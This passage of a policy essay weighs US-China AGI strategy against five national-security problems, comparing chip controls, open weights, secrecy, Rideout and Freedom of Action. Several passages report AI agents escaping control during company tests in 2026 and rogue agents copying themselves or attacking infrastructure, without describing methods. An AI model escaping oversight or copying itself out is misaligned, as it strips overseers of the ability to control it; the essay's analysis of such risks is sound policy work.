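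The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. No single moment would then force a government to choose between attacking and accepting defeat. Mazarr sees no sign that either government expects such a moment yet, but admits that a clear threshold could change this. The November 2026 forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher is likely within about a year make that exception more important. China may also see heavy American investment to avoid falling behind as an attempt to win, whatever Washington promises. The two governments discussed AI in 2026, and talks can reduce such suspicions, but either side could easily break a promise not to attack.

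### Six routes to war

Mitre himself thinks AI probably won't cause a major war. In July 2025, he, Burdette, Mueller and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One of the six is a shift in the balance of power, which could lead to a preventive attack.

Mueller's paper for the collection gives a good reason for this relative calm. For AI to cause a war, it would have to give leaders a new motive to fight, and deterrence would also have to fail. Leaders have often had motives to attack one another in the past 80 years, but wars between states have been rare, and a war between great powers would be so destructive that it is the easiest kind to deter. Mueller sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much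 more dangerous.

Even an unlikely war can be worth a great deal of effort to prevent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI gives a great power a strong motive to attack another in the next decade, and a 5 percent chance that deterrence then fails. The chance of war by this route is 1 percent, which is very high if the war could become nuclear.

Mueller's argument is also less reassuring about small, deniable attacks. A state might expect, perhaps correctly, to get away with corrupting a rival's training data. But if the victim discovered the sabotage and retaliated, neither side could be sure that the conflict would stay small.

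## Where solving one problem makes another worse

If a country hides its AI laboratories to protect them from sabotage, its rival has to guess what is inside, and bad guesses are a large part of the instability problem. Mitre and Predd's central claim is that such conflicts occur across all five problems, and that proposals that help with one often ignore another or make it worse. They think this is why analysts of AGI so often talk past each other.

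If American companies publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, they could keep allied countries from building their industries on Chinese models, but terrorists could also use the American ones.

Ignoring a problem is much less serious than worsening it. Better screening of DNA orders does nothing about a Chinese cyberattack, but a government can add a second measure for that. It faces a trade-off only when a measure against one problem makes another worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also found in an overview of AI misuse that no single strategy is enough and that many risks need "seemingly contradictory approaches".

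The table shows how four measures would probably affect the five problems from the American point of view.

| Measure | Wonder weapons | Systemic shifts | Nonexperts | Independent AI agents | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | Disputed | Disputed | Probably worsens | Probably worsens | Worsens, but disputed |
| Export controls on chips | Eases | Disputed | Little effect | Little effect | Disputed |
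| Public release of weights | Disputed | Eases | Worsens | Disputed | Eases somewhat |
| Strict secrecy | Eases | Worsens | Eases | Worsens | Disputed |

### A crash programme to build AGI first

In a crash programme, the government would put enormous amounts of money, electricity and talent into reaching AGI before China. The main attraction is that no rival could surprise America with a wonder weapon America already had. But this works only if America's lead is long enough to matter, and a crash programme could shorten that lead.

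Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. America could spend almost six months on safety testing and still finish first. A crash programme then cuts the American time by a third, to 16 months. If China does nothing, the lead grows to 14 months. But if China starts its own programme and also cuts its time by a third, to 20 months, the lead shrinks to four months. America would get AGI sooner but have two months less for safety testing.

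China would probably respond to an American crash programme. RAND's prisoner's dilemma model of the race suggests that both countries will keep having an incentive to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate. A crash programme would therefore probably worsen the problem of independent AI agents. A single government project can pause without losing customers to another American company, but officials who started it out of fear of China would find it hard to pause while China was catching up.

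The effect on nonexperts also depends mostly on timing. The government could keep its own model away from the public, but other developers would eventually produce similar ones. In the example, biologists would have eight fewer months to improve DNA screening before the first AGI arrived.

A national project would also take chips and engineers that factories, hospitals and army units could have used. This is a bad trade if power depends on adoption, as RAND's paper on the "diffusion marathon" argued, but a much better one if an AGI can speed up its own adoption.

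Faster American development of AGI would add to instability, because China would have more reason to think that America was about to gain a decisive lead, and so more reason to attack. In the Two Moonshots games, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that belief in a first-mover advantage drove support for options that could make a crisis less stable. Kreps, who makes the main case for going faster in RAND's collection on the AGI race, also wants the race to be more open, but a government would probably run a crash programme in secret.

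### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls ease the wonder weapon problem in a way that guarding the models can't, because China would still need a great many chips to run a stolen American model, or an equally good one built by a Chinese company, on the scale of Mitre's million programmers.

The controls' effect on systemic shifts depends on how long the competition lasts. Chinese factories and hospitals need chips to use AI, so the controls slow adoption at first. But they also guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers and force Chinese laboratories to get more out of the chips they have. The case for the controls is therefore stronger if the competition is settled in the next three years than if it lasts thirty, because over the longer period they could create a stronger competitor.

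Export controls mostly don't affect nonexperts, who need only a subscription to someone else's model. The controls might have an indirect effect, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and a chip shortage could delay the next ones. But a company without enough chips to serve its customers also has a reason to let them download and run its models on their own machines, so even the direction of this effect is unclear. The controls also don't restrain American companies, several of which had agents escape during tests in 2026.

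The effect on instability is more disputed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-takes-all view of AI in Washington raises the risk of war, including one over Taiwan. Most of the best AI chips come from Taiwanese factories, and if China can't buy those chips, it has less to lose from a war that stops production. But an American government that feels safely ahead has less reason to sabotage Chinese projects.

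Events in 2026 show that export controls don't rule out diplomacy. Washington tightened its limits on AI chips just before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and the two leaders still discussed AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They might have achieved more without the new limits. Loosening the rules may also have little immediate effect. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported in September that chips the United States had already licensed for sale to China were still not moving.

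### Public release of model weights

Publishing a model's weights most clearly harms the effort to keep dangerous weapons away from nonexperts. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can close suspicious accounts and add or fix filters. Once someone has a copy on their own computer, the company can't do any of this to that copy or take it back.

If a published model turns out to be misaligned, nobody could shut down every copy. But publication also lets thousands of outside researchers examine and test the model, which makes them more likely to find the fault. The overall effect on the risk from independent AI agents therefore depends on whether researchers find the faults before the agents do serious damage.

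Publishing a model makes it harder for any one state to monopolise a wonder weapon, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair their own flaws. But attackers get the model on the same day, and an attack may take less time than a repair. People who think America should protect its lead would also object that publication gives that lead away.

The benefits for adoption are clearer. A small company or a poor ally's army can use a free model without sending its data to a foreign server. Governments can also test a published model instead of guessing what it can do, which should reduce instability a little. The effect will stay small while companies keep their strongest models unpublished.

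Delaying the release of a model's weights would ease the conflict between publishing them and protecting them. A company could first give the model to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos in Project Glasswing, and publish the weights after the defenders had repaired the most important software. This is more promising against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, because engineers can fix a known software flaw in weeks or months, but nobody can vaccinate a population against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

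### Strict secrecy at AI companies

A company can have either security or secrecy without the other. Security prevents a thief from copying a model, while secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing what the model can do or how the company made it.

Secrecy helps a country maintain a lead in weapons and keeps dangerous methods from nonexperts. Anthropic and OpenAI were surely sensible to withhold the details of the cryptographic flaws they announced in December 2026, because much of the world hadn't yet replaced the vulnerable systems.

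But secrecy makes independent AI agents more dangerous. The public knows that agents from several companies escaped during tests in 2026 because the companies disclosed it. If they had all kept quiet, each might have concluded that its own incident was a fluke. Secrecy also slows adoption because useful ideas take longer to spread.

The effect on instability could go either way, since secrecy makes a rival more fearful but also hides the targets.

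Companies can reduce the harm by admitting a few trusted inspectors, as Anthropic did with METR, though Anthropic's redactions meant outsiders still had to take much on trust. Such inspectors may satisfy the American government, but Chinese officials have no particular reason to believe them.

### Measures that help with several problems

Many of these conflicts arise from measures that are too broad. For example, a company can keep the details of a dangerous experiment secret and still publish a full account of how its agent escaped. A government can also control the largest chip shipments without trying to stop Chinese hospitals from using AI.

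Even the most careful design would not resolve the conflict between American and Chinese security. If America makes itself safer by getting far ahead of China, China becomes less safe, and its response may put America in danger again. CNAS (2026) expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in "constant tension", and advises American policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation. The best measures therefore protect one country without threatening another.

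Better security for model weights seems to help with several of the five problems at once. Weights that are well protected are harder for a hostile state to steal as a potential wonder weapon, and harder for a terrorist group to obtain and run without the model's filters. Some of the same barriers could stop a misaligned model from copying itself to outside computers. A well-protected project is also harder to sabotage, which makes a preventive attack less attractive.

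However, security protects an advantage only while it lasts, and open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months. Mueller suggested that China might settle for copying American work. If better security prevented that, China might have more to fear from losing the race and more reason to act before it ended. Better security therefore doesn't clearly reduce instability, but it is still worth having because theft would also put the models in the hands of people far more reckless than the Chinese government.

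Stronger cyber defence does better because it makes a disarming first strike less likely to succeed and limits the damage that amateur hackers can do. It also leaves fewer computers for a rogue agent to take over. Companies can adopt AI with less risk, which matters because RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Cyber defence does almost nothing about biological weapons, but it doesn't make them more dangerous.

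The main worry is that a country with perfect cyber defences might feel free to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences partly for a similar reason, since a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The risk depends on what the country defends. China also becomes safer if American engineers fix a flaw in an operating system that both countries use and publish the fix. But if they protect only American military networks, China may reasonably wonder whether the United States is planning an attack.

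Work on cyber defence can also help attackers. Attackers can use the same models that defenders use to find flaws. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the repair. Defenders benefit most when they get the models first and install repairs quickly.

Frelinger and Mueller rely on resilience in their strategy for similar reasons. It can discourage attacks without slowing American AI down.

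### What pushes the United States and China together or apart

In a paper announced in August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND used the five problems to ask what would push the United States and China towards conflict, competition or cooperation. They concluded that AGI could make war more likely but could also give both governments reasons to cooperate. Some cooperation would probably leave both better able to avoid bad outcomes. They didn't expect it to happen by itself, and called for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" to begin right away.

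Wonder weapons create the strongest pressure towards conflict, because a government that waits may lose its chance to respond. Even so, neither the United States nor China wants an AI to start a nuclear war by mistake. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Such agreement would be welcome, since traditional arms control is in poor shape. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

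Systemic shifts mostly encourage competition, because they happen slowly and a country that is falling behind can try to adopt AI faster instead of going to war. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that the administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, gave similar advice in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026). Because they served in the same administration, their judgments are not independent.

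The problem of nonexperts gives the United States and China a good reason to cooperate, because an engineered virus could kill people in either country. Members of a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have considered whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and whether that would be enough without other countries. Root also found that shared dangers could support cooperation on nonproliferation. But China has the best open-weight models, so it would give up more than the United States would under an agreement to restrict them.

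Both governments would also lose if AI agents escaped human control, and Predd and colleagues based their proposed common ground partly on this. Editors at Fudan University in Shanghai were most struck by their claim that both countries want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course. This is encouraging, though university editors don't make Chinese policy. The shared interest may also be hard to see in a crisis. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, some players suspected China of an attack that rogue agents had carried out.

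Instability encourages both conflict and cooperation, since fear of a surprise attack is a reason to attack first and also a reason to install a hotline. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. That depends on whether each can tell that the other is holding back. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither government has to rely on the other's good intentions. This is a better basis for an agreement than trust, but someone would still have to detect the warning signs inside private laboratories.

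### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May, but signed nothing.

Trump and Xi met again at the White House in late September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The most concrete result was a plan for a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but reports differed on how firm the plan was. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to create the channel. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) described only an agreement to discuss it, and quoted US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as confirming "no specific new AI developments". According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

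The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen are even harder to reconcile. Trump described an agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this. Trump also used the meeting to oppose global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

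A president can reject global rules and accept a deal with one rival without contradiction. But an agreement that each side describes differently gives neither much reason to change its plans. For example, "human control" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

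These events fit Chase and Marcellino's analysis fairly well. The two governments kept competing over chips, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed among the big unresolved disputes. They also began to cooperate on accidents and human control, where their interests overlap most. But the diplomacy looks much less deliberate and calibrated than Chase and Marcellino wanted.

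An incident channel could still be useful, mainly for dealing with rogue agents and the instability they might cause. Suppose an AI attack hits American ports, officials think there is a 50 percent chance that China ordered it, and China uses the channel to deny it. China would certainly deny the attack if it were innocent, but it would probably do so if it were guilty too, say 95 percent of the time. The denial should therefore lower the officials' estimate of China's guilt only slightly, to about 49 percent.

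Suppose China also sends computer records showing that an agent escaped from one of its companies. An innocent China could produce convincing records 80 percent of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 10 percent of the time. If the records are convincing, the chance of guilt falls to about 11 percent, which might be enough to prevent retaliation.

The channel is therefore much more useful if the two countries agree beforehand on what evidence they will send. That evidence would reveal something about how a company's models work and how well the company guards them, which both governments usually want to keep secret. They could limit the exchange to a short list of facts, such as when an agent escaped and which networks it reached, and test the channel with a harmless incident before they need it.

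## National strategies judged against the five problems

In March 2025, Mitre told the Senate that national security officials should find out what the technology can do now, experiment with it to look for military and intelligence uses, and have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

Mitre said the experiments need enough computing power and the right networks, and that the people who would use the AI in the field should get to try it. For example, a logistics officer is more likely than an analyst in Washington to notice that a model plans supply routes as if every bridge could carry a tank.

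These steps are cheap and would be useful under almost any forecast, but they don't cover the five problems evenly. Experiments mainly help with wonder weapons and systemic shifts, while contingency plans mainly help with rogue agents. None of them would keep a novice from making a weapon or reduce China's fear of American AI. Mitre's two examples of contingencies also leave out crises at home. But in the 26 economic games that Sytsma and three co-authors analysed, players wanted playbooks for a period when the economy, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all fail.

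Chorev and Predd (2025) make a historical argument for this kind of planning in their Foreign Affairs essay, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly hadn't planned for the hardest form the events might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could surprise policymakers in the same way this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term.

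The examples show that surprises are harmful, but Chorev and Predd chose them in hindsight, and planners also worried about many crises that never came. A larger difficulty is that planners can assume different worst cases. Someone who assumes the worst about China will want to speed up American AI, while someone who assumes the worst about AI will want to slow it down, so each may bring about the disaster the other fears. The advice works best for preparations that help in both cases, such as deciding in advance who may order a data centre to disconnect.

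### Six goals for a national strategy

Mazarr and Agachi considered what a strategy should be for. In November 2025 they described six archetypes, or pure types, of national AI strategy. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *RAND’s Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, names them roughly as follows:

1. **Technology leadership.** Stay ahead in frontier models, chips and computing power.
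2. **Domestic diffusion.** Put AI to use throughout the American economy.
3. **Global network predominance.** Make the United States the hub for the world's AI chips, cloud services and data centres.
4. **Domestic safety and alignment.** License models, set up safety institutions and prepare for emergencies.
5. **Benefits for Americans.** Make sure that AI improves jobs, health care and education.
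6. **Benefits for the world.** Use AI for problems such as disease and poverty abroad, and gain goodwill by doing so.

A chatbot's summary is not a very reliable source for the details of the six strategies, but all six are recognisable positions in American debates. Each also has a typical way of failing. For example, if one country makes itself the hub for everyone's AI, other countries have a reason to build an alternative.

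Comparing the list with the five problems reveals a gap, since none of its six items has preventing a war over AI as its main goal. Leadership mainly guards against a foreign wonder weapon, diffusion and the two kinds of shared benefit help with systemic shifts, and safety covers nonexperts and rogue agents. Sharing benefits abroad, such as a malaria cure developed with American models, might calm other countries somewhat, but it is unlikely to stop China from worrying about American military AI.

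Mazarr and Agachi end with "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking under any archetype, rather than asking the government to pick one. These steps are a sensible start, but they leave out the hard choices, which somebody will regret.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is mostly about the missing goal. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out an attack doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first radar warning, which may be a false alarm.

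Frelinger and Mueller want something similar for AI. They would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster and with as many long-term options as possible. They don't propose trying to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

Rideout has an advantage over a sprint because fewer things have to go right. An unsigned blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists five assumptions behind a sprint: America gets AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

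According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch foreign developments, with coordination through the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The critique argues that they contradict themselves by doubting that spies could tell when a rival is close to AGI, which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires, while expecting the new centre to spot dangerous military applications in time.

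This objection is weaker than it looks. An army has to test a drone swarm and teach people to use it, which leaves more traces than a training run inside a private company. Mistakes also have very different consequences. If American intelligence wrongly reports a new Chinese weapon, the United States wastes money on a countermeasure, but under MAIM a false report could lead to an attack on a data centre.

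The critique is stronger on self-improving AI. A hardened missile silo still works if the enemy's missiles improve slowly, but a rival whose AI doubled its own research speed every few months might soon be too far ahead to catch. A country could then survive the first shock and still lose. Rideout has two partial defences. It leaves American companies free to keep developing AI, so they would probably not be far behind. A submarine crew also doesn't need the best AI to launch a missile, as long as the rival's AI can't find the submarine.

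Frelinger and Mueller reportedly call Rideout relatively cheap. According to the critique, this is doubtful because backup data centres and dispersed engineers cost money and might slow innovation. Jackson gives the best reply, although not in defence of Rideout. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly linked systems will have accidents however careful people are. Jackson argues that if AI accidents keep happening, even a modest advantage in coping with them could add up to a decisive one.

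Suppose AI would make two countries grow by 4 percent a year if nothing went wrong. One loses 1.5 percentage points a year to accidents. The other spends half a point a year on resilience and loses only half a point to accidents. The first then grows by 2.5 percent a year and the second by 3 percent, so after 20 years the second country's economy has gained about 10 percent relative to the first's. If the same resilience cost more than one point a year, the second country would fall behind. The case for Rideout therefore depends heavily on resilience being "relatively cheap", and someone should estimate its cost.

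### Keeping every option open

RAND took the idea of long-term options further in September 2026 with *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. The paper proposes that the United States follow a strategy called Freedom of Action and invest now in keeping very different approaches to superintelligence available, because nobody knows yet which one is right. The strategy's stated aim is both American advantage and the survival of humanity "with agency", meaning that people still control their own future.

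According to Clark, the strategy has four components:

- **A human-AI ecosystem.** Invest in AI safety and in tools that preserve human agency, share the benefits of AI, and prepare society for disruption.
- **An AI security architecture.** Learn to track the most advanced AI at home and abroad, including the computing power behind it, and develop technology that could verify an agreement.
- **Reformed national security institutions.** Overhaul them so that they can use AI and cope with the changes it brings.
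- **A greater capacity to respond.** Give citizens, firms and officials better information about AI, and write emergency plans before a crisis.

The options are seven archetypes of what a country might do about a superintelligence, including stopping one. They have little in common with Mazarr and Agachi's six, which mostly describe what a country might want from AI.

| Family | Archetype | What the United States would do |
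|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress everyone else's |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and the ability to recover from incidents |
| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
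| Denial | Continuity of Society | Build hardened, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid iteration to make AI safe |

Deterrence looks like the MAIM proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues, but with an American halt added.

The right strategy depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme.

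The choice of strategy depends on the answers in combination. If the danger is close and countries can agree to hold back, a moratorium makes sense. If they can't agree, the alternative is Deterrence, which requires the United States to be able to suppress foreign programmes. If it can't do that, and coexistence is impossible, only the settlements remain. If the danger is distant and coexistence looks feasible, there is much less reason to stop development, and the choice between Dominance and Co-Development depends mainly on whether a decisive lead is possible.

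An official who favours Moratorium and one who favours Dominance can work out which of the five questions they disagree on, and then look for evidence on that question.

The weakness of Freedom of Action is that keeping some options open closes others. Secrecy and chip controls may help the United States hold the lead it needs to keep Dominance available, but they also make China less likely to join a consortium. Options also expire with time. Inspectors could verify a halt more easily before governments have built hidden data centres, and if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a verification system that takes five years to develop will come too late. More money helps with some of this, but a president would still have to give up certain options to keep others.

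Clark thinks current American strategy is mostly Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. The criticism partly applies to Clark's own work, since Clark co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems.

### The rubric applied

Four strategies make a good trial of the rubric because they differ so much: Acceleration, a verified moratorium, Rideout and Freedom of Action.

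American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues for something close to Acceleration. The consultancy, co-founded by Donald Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, wants American chips, cloud services and models to be so good and so cheap that governments and firms everywhere choose them over Chinese ones. The paper warns that China is closing the gap and giving its models away. This plan addresses one of the five races Kahl and Mitre describe, the race to shape the global AI ecosystem.

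Opponents of Acceleration doubt that winning the race would bring lasting dominance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance America had after the Soviet Union fell. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this a mirage. It also compares the $100 billion to $500 billion that investors promised to Stargate, a private American data centre venture, with the Manhattan Project's cost of about $30 billion in today's money. With that much private money at stake, Acceleration happens unless the government acts to pursue another strategy.

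The most detailed proposal for slowing down is AI Futures' *AI 2040*, by several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately make their AI chips vulnerable to destruction by one another, which the proposal calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This is looser than a full moratorium, because AI keeps improving for years. It also gives countries a way to respond to cheating, but a deal that depends on countries being able to destroy each other's data centres has some of the dangers of MAIM.

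The table gives this reference's own assessment, not RAND's. It assumes that governments carry out each strategy competently and that China supports the moratorium.

| Problem | Acceleration | Verified moratorium | Rideout | Freedom of Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | **Mixed.** America is likelier to get one first, but rivals may catch up within months. | **Helps.** Nobody openly develops one, though a secret project would have no competition. | **Helps.** A hardened country can survive the first blow and develop a counter. | **Helps somewhat.** Better tracking of foreign AI gives earlier warning. |
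| Systemic shifts | **Mixed.** Firms adopt AI quickly, but nothing cushions people who lose their jobs. | **Helps somewhat.** Institutions get time to adjust, but existing AI keeps spreading. | **Little effect.** Protecting data centres doesn't replace lost wages or taxes. | **Helps.** It prepares society for disruption and reforms the security institutions. |
| Nonexperts | **Worsens.** Better mentors reach the public before defences are ready. | **Helps somewhat.** It stops better mentors, but nobody can recall models already downloaded. | **Little effect.** Its measures are meant for hostile states, not lone attackers. | **Helps somewhat.** Safety research and emergency plans help, but materials also need controls. |
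| Independent AI agents | **Worsens.** Companies fix faults after the harm, which may be too late. | **Helps.** Researchers get time before more capable agents exist. | **Helps somewhat.** Hardened systems give an agent less to take over. | **Helps.** It pays for safety research and tools that keep people in control. |
| Instability | **Worsens.** China has more reason to fear a sudden American lead. | **Helps.** The fear of losing a race fades, unless someone suspects cheating. | **Helps.** Attacks on AI projects are less likely to succeed. | **Mixed.** It pays for verification, but keeps Dominance available. |

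The moratorium looks best mainly because the table lists the effects it would have if it worked. The table leaves out most of the difficulty, which is getting China to sign and then catching violators. Acceleration is easy to carry out but does badly on three of the five problems.

Rideout's column has a clear gap, because a resilient data centre doesn't protect against an engineered virus. A government that chose Rideout would need a separate programme for DNA screening and vaccines, which wouldn't conflict with the strategy. The rubric is most useful for finding gaps like this.

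The table rates Freedom of Action poorly on instability, even though the strategy includes technology for verifying agreements, because China can see that Washington is preserving its ability to suppress other countries' AI. Since China can't see American intentions, it would be reckless for it to assume that no future president will use that ability. A narrower strategy that publicly ruled out Dominance might be more reassuring, but it would leave the United States worse off if a hostile state were about to gain a decisive lead.

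### How much each problem should count

The rubric has no weights, so two analysts can agree on every cell and still rank the strategies differently. Suppose they give Rideout and Freedom of Action these invented scores out of ten:

| Problem | Rideout | Freedom of Action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wonder weapons | 7 | 4 |
| Systemic shifts | 2 | 6 |
| Nonexperts | 1 | 4 |
| Independent AI agents | 3 | 6 |
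| Instability | 8 | 4 |

Weighting all five problems equally gives Rideout an average score of 4.2 and Freedom of Action 4.8. An analyst who thinks war between great powers is the main danger might instead give wonder weapons and instability 35 percent of the weight each and the other three problems 10 percent each, which puts Rideout ahead by 5.85 to 4.4. If weight is divided evenly within each of these two groups, Rideout takes the lead once wonder weapons and instability together get more than about 49 percent.

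Missing probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a moratorium scores 8 if it works and 1 if it fails, because honest countries stop while a country that cheats continues. Its expected score is 1 + 7*q*, where *q* is the chance that it works. That beats the 4.8 of Freedom of Action only if *q* is above 54 percent. Studying the five problems won't settle a disagreement about a moratorium between an analyst who thinks China will never accept inspectors and one who thinks China is eager to accept them.

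A defender of the rubric can argue that fixed weights would only hide these disagreements. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. A weight of 35 percent would have made that dispute look more precise without settling it. This is a fair reply, but a government still has to divide its budget, and doing so implicitly assigns weights.

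*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, by Predd and colleagues, names two interdependent prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI. People and AI must be able to coexist in an ecosystem that leaves people with meaningful agency, and a global security architecture must keep relations between rivals stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. If both are necessary, adding up a strategy's scores is the wrong way to judge it, because an excellent result on one prerequisite could make up for a terrible result on the other.

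A strategy with a 90 percent chance of keeping the peace and a 10 percent chance of preserving human agency has the same average probability as one with a 50 percent chance of each. But if the two outcomes are independent and both are necessary, the first strategy succeeds 9 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. Even analysts who disagree strongly about how to weight the two outcomes should then prefer the second.

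This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Rideout is stronger on stability and Freedom of Action is stronger on agency, so a combination is more promising than either alone. Freedom of Action's first two components are already close to the two prerequisites. But the prerequisites are broad enough that a supporter of Acceleration could reply that rapid iteration is the best way to learn to live with AI. Predd and colleagues' formula gives no obvious way to refute this.

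### Whose security the five problems measure

Mitre and Predd wrote for the US government, and four of the five problems are easiest to see from its position. Under the first problem, for example, an American wonder weapon would count as a success, though people in Brazil or Indonesia might not see it that way.

The rubric is also poor at detecting abuse by the people in charge. A future president could use AGI to monitor every citizen and replace the officials who would refuse an illegal order. The AI would be doing exactly what the president wanted, so it wouldn't be misaligned or out of control. No novice would have a weapon of mass destruction, and the country might be stronger abroad than ever, with its rivals deterred. The damage to democratic institutions could come under systemic shifts, but Mitre defined those as changes in the balance of power among states, and a dictatorship could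 gain power relative to other states.

The United States might still be ahead of China even if one company controlled the only AGI and used it to decide elections or ruin its competitors.

Others treat this as one of the main dangers. *AI 2040* says its forecasters had expected the race to end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for setting up institutions and policies now to prevent extreme concentration of power, because agreements to share power may not be feasible once AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. That seems right, since it is much easier for a legislature to limit a power that nobody has yet.

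A strategy that scores well against the five problems may create a danger they leave out. Dominance, for instance, would concentrate an enormous amount of AI in very few American hands. Mitre and Predd set out to list hard problems of *national security*, so the omission is defensible, but only if someone else is assessing that danger.

Predd and colleagues' requirement that people keep meaningful agency is more helpful. Citizens under an all-seeing government would have very little agency, so a strategy that led to such a government would fail the requirement. To be useful, the requirement has to cover people in general, because a dictator would satisfy it if it meant only that some humans remain in charge.

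*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) gives the best answer to what American leaders owe people abroad. It borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons for acting that apply to anyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that depend on who you are, such as a parent's duty to a child. On this view, American leaders have a special duty to protect Americans, but they also have a reason to prevent grave harm to people anywhere.

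Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible at all, rather than be weighed against the interests of a leader's own citizens. Leaders may favour their own citizens only when choosing among the strategies that remain. A president may therefore subsidise American chip factories at Taiwan's expense, but may not adopt a plan that makes America a little safer from China by making a worldwide pandemic much more likely, even if Americans would get the vaccine first.

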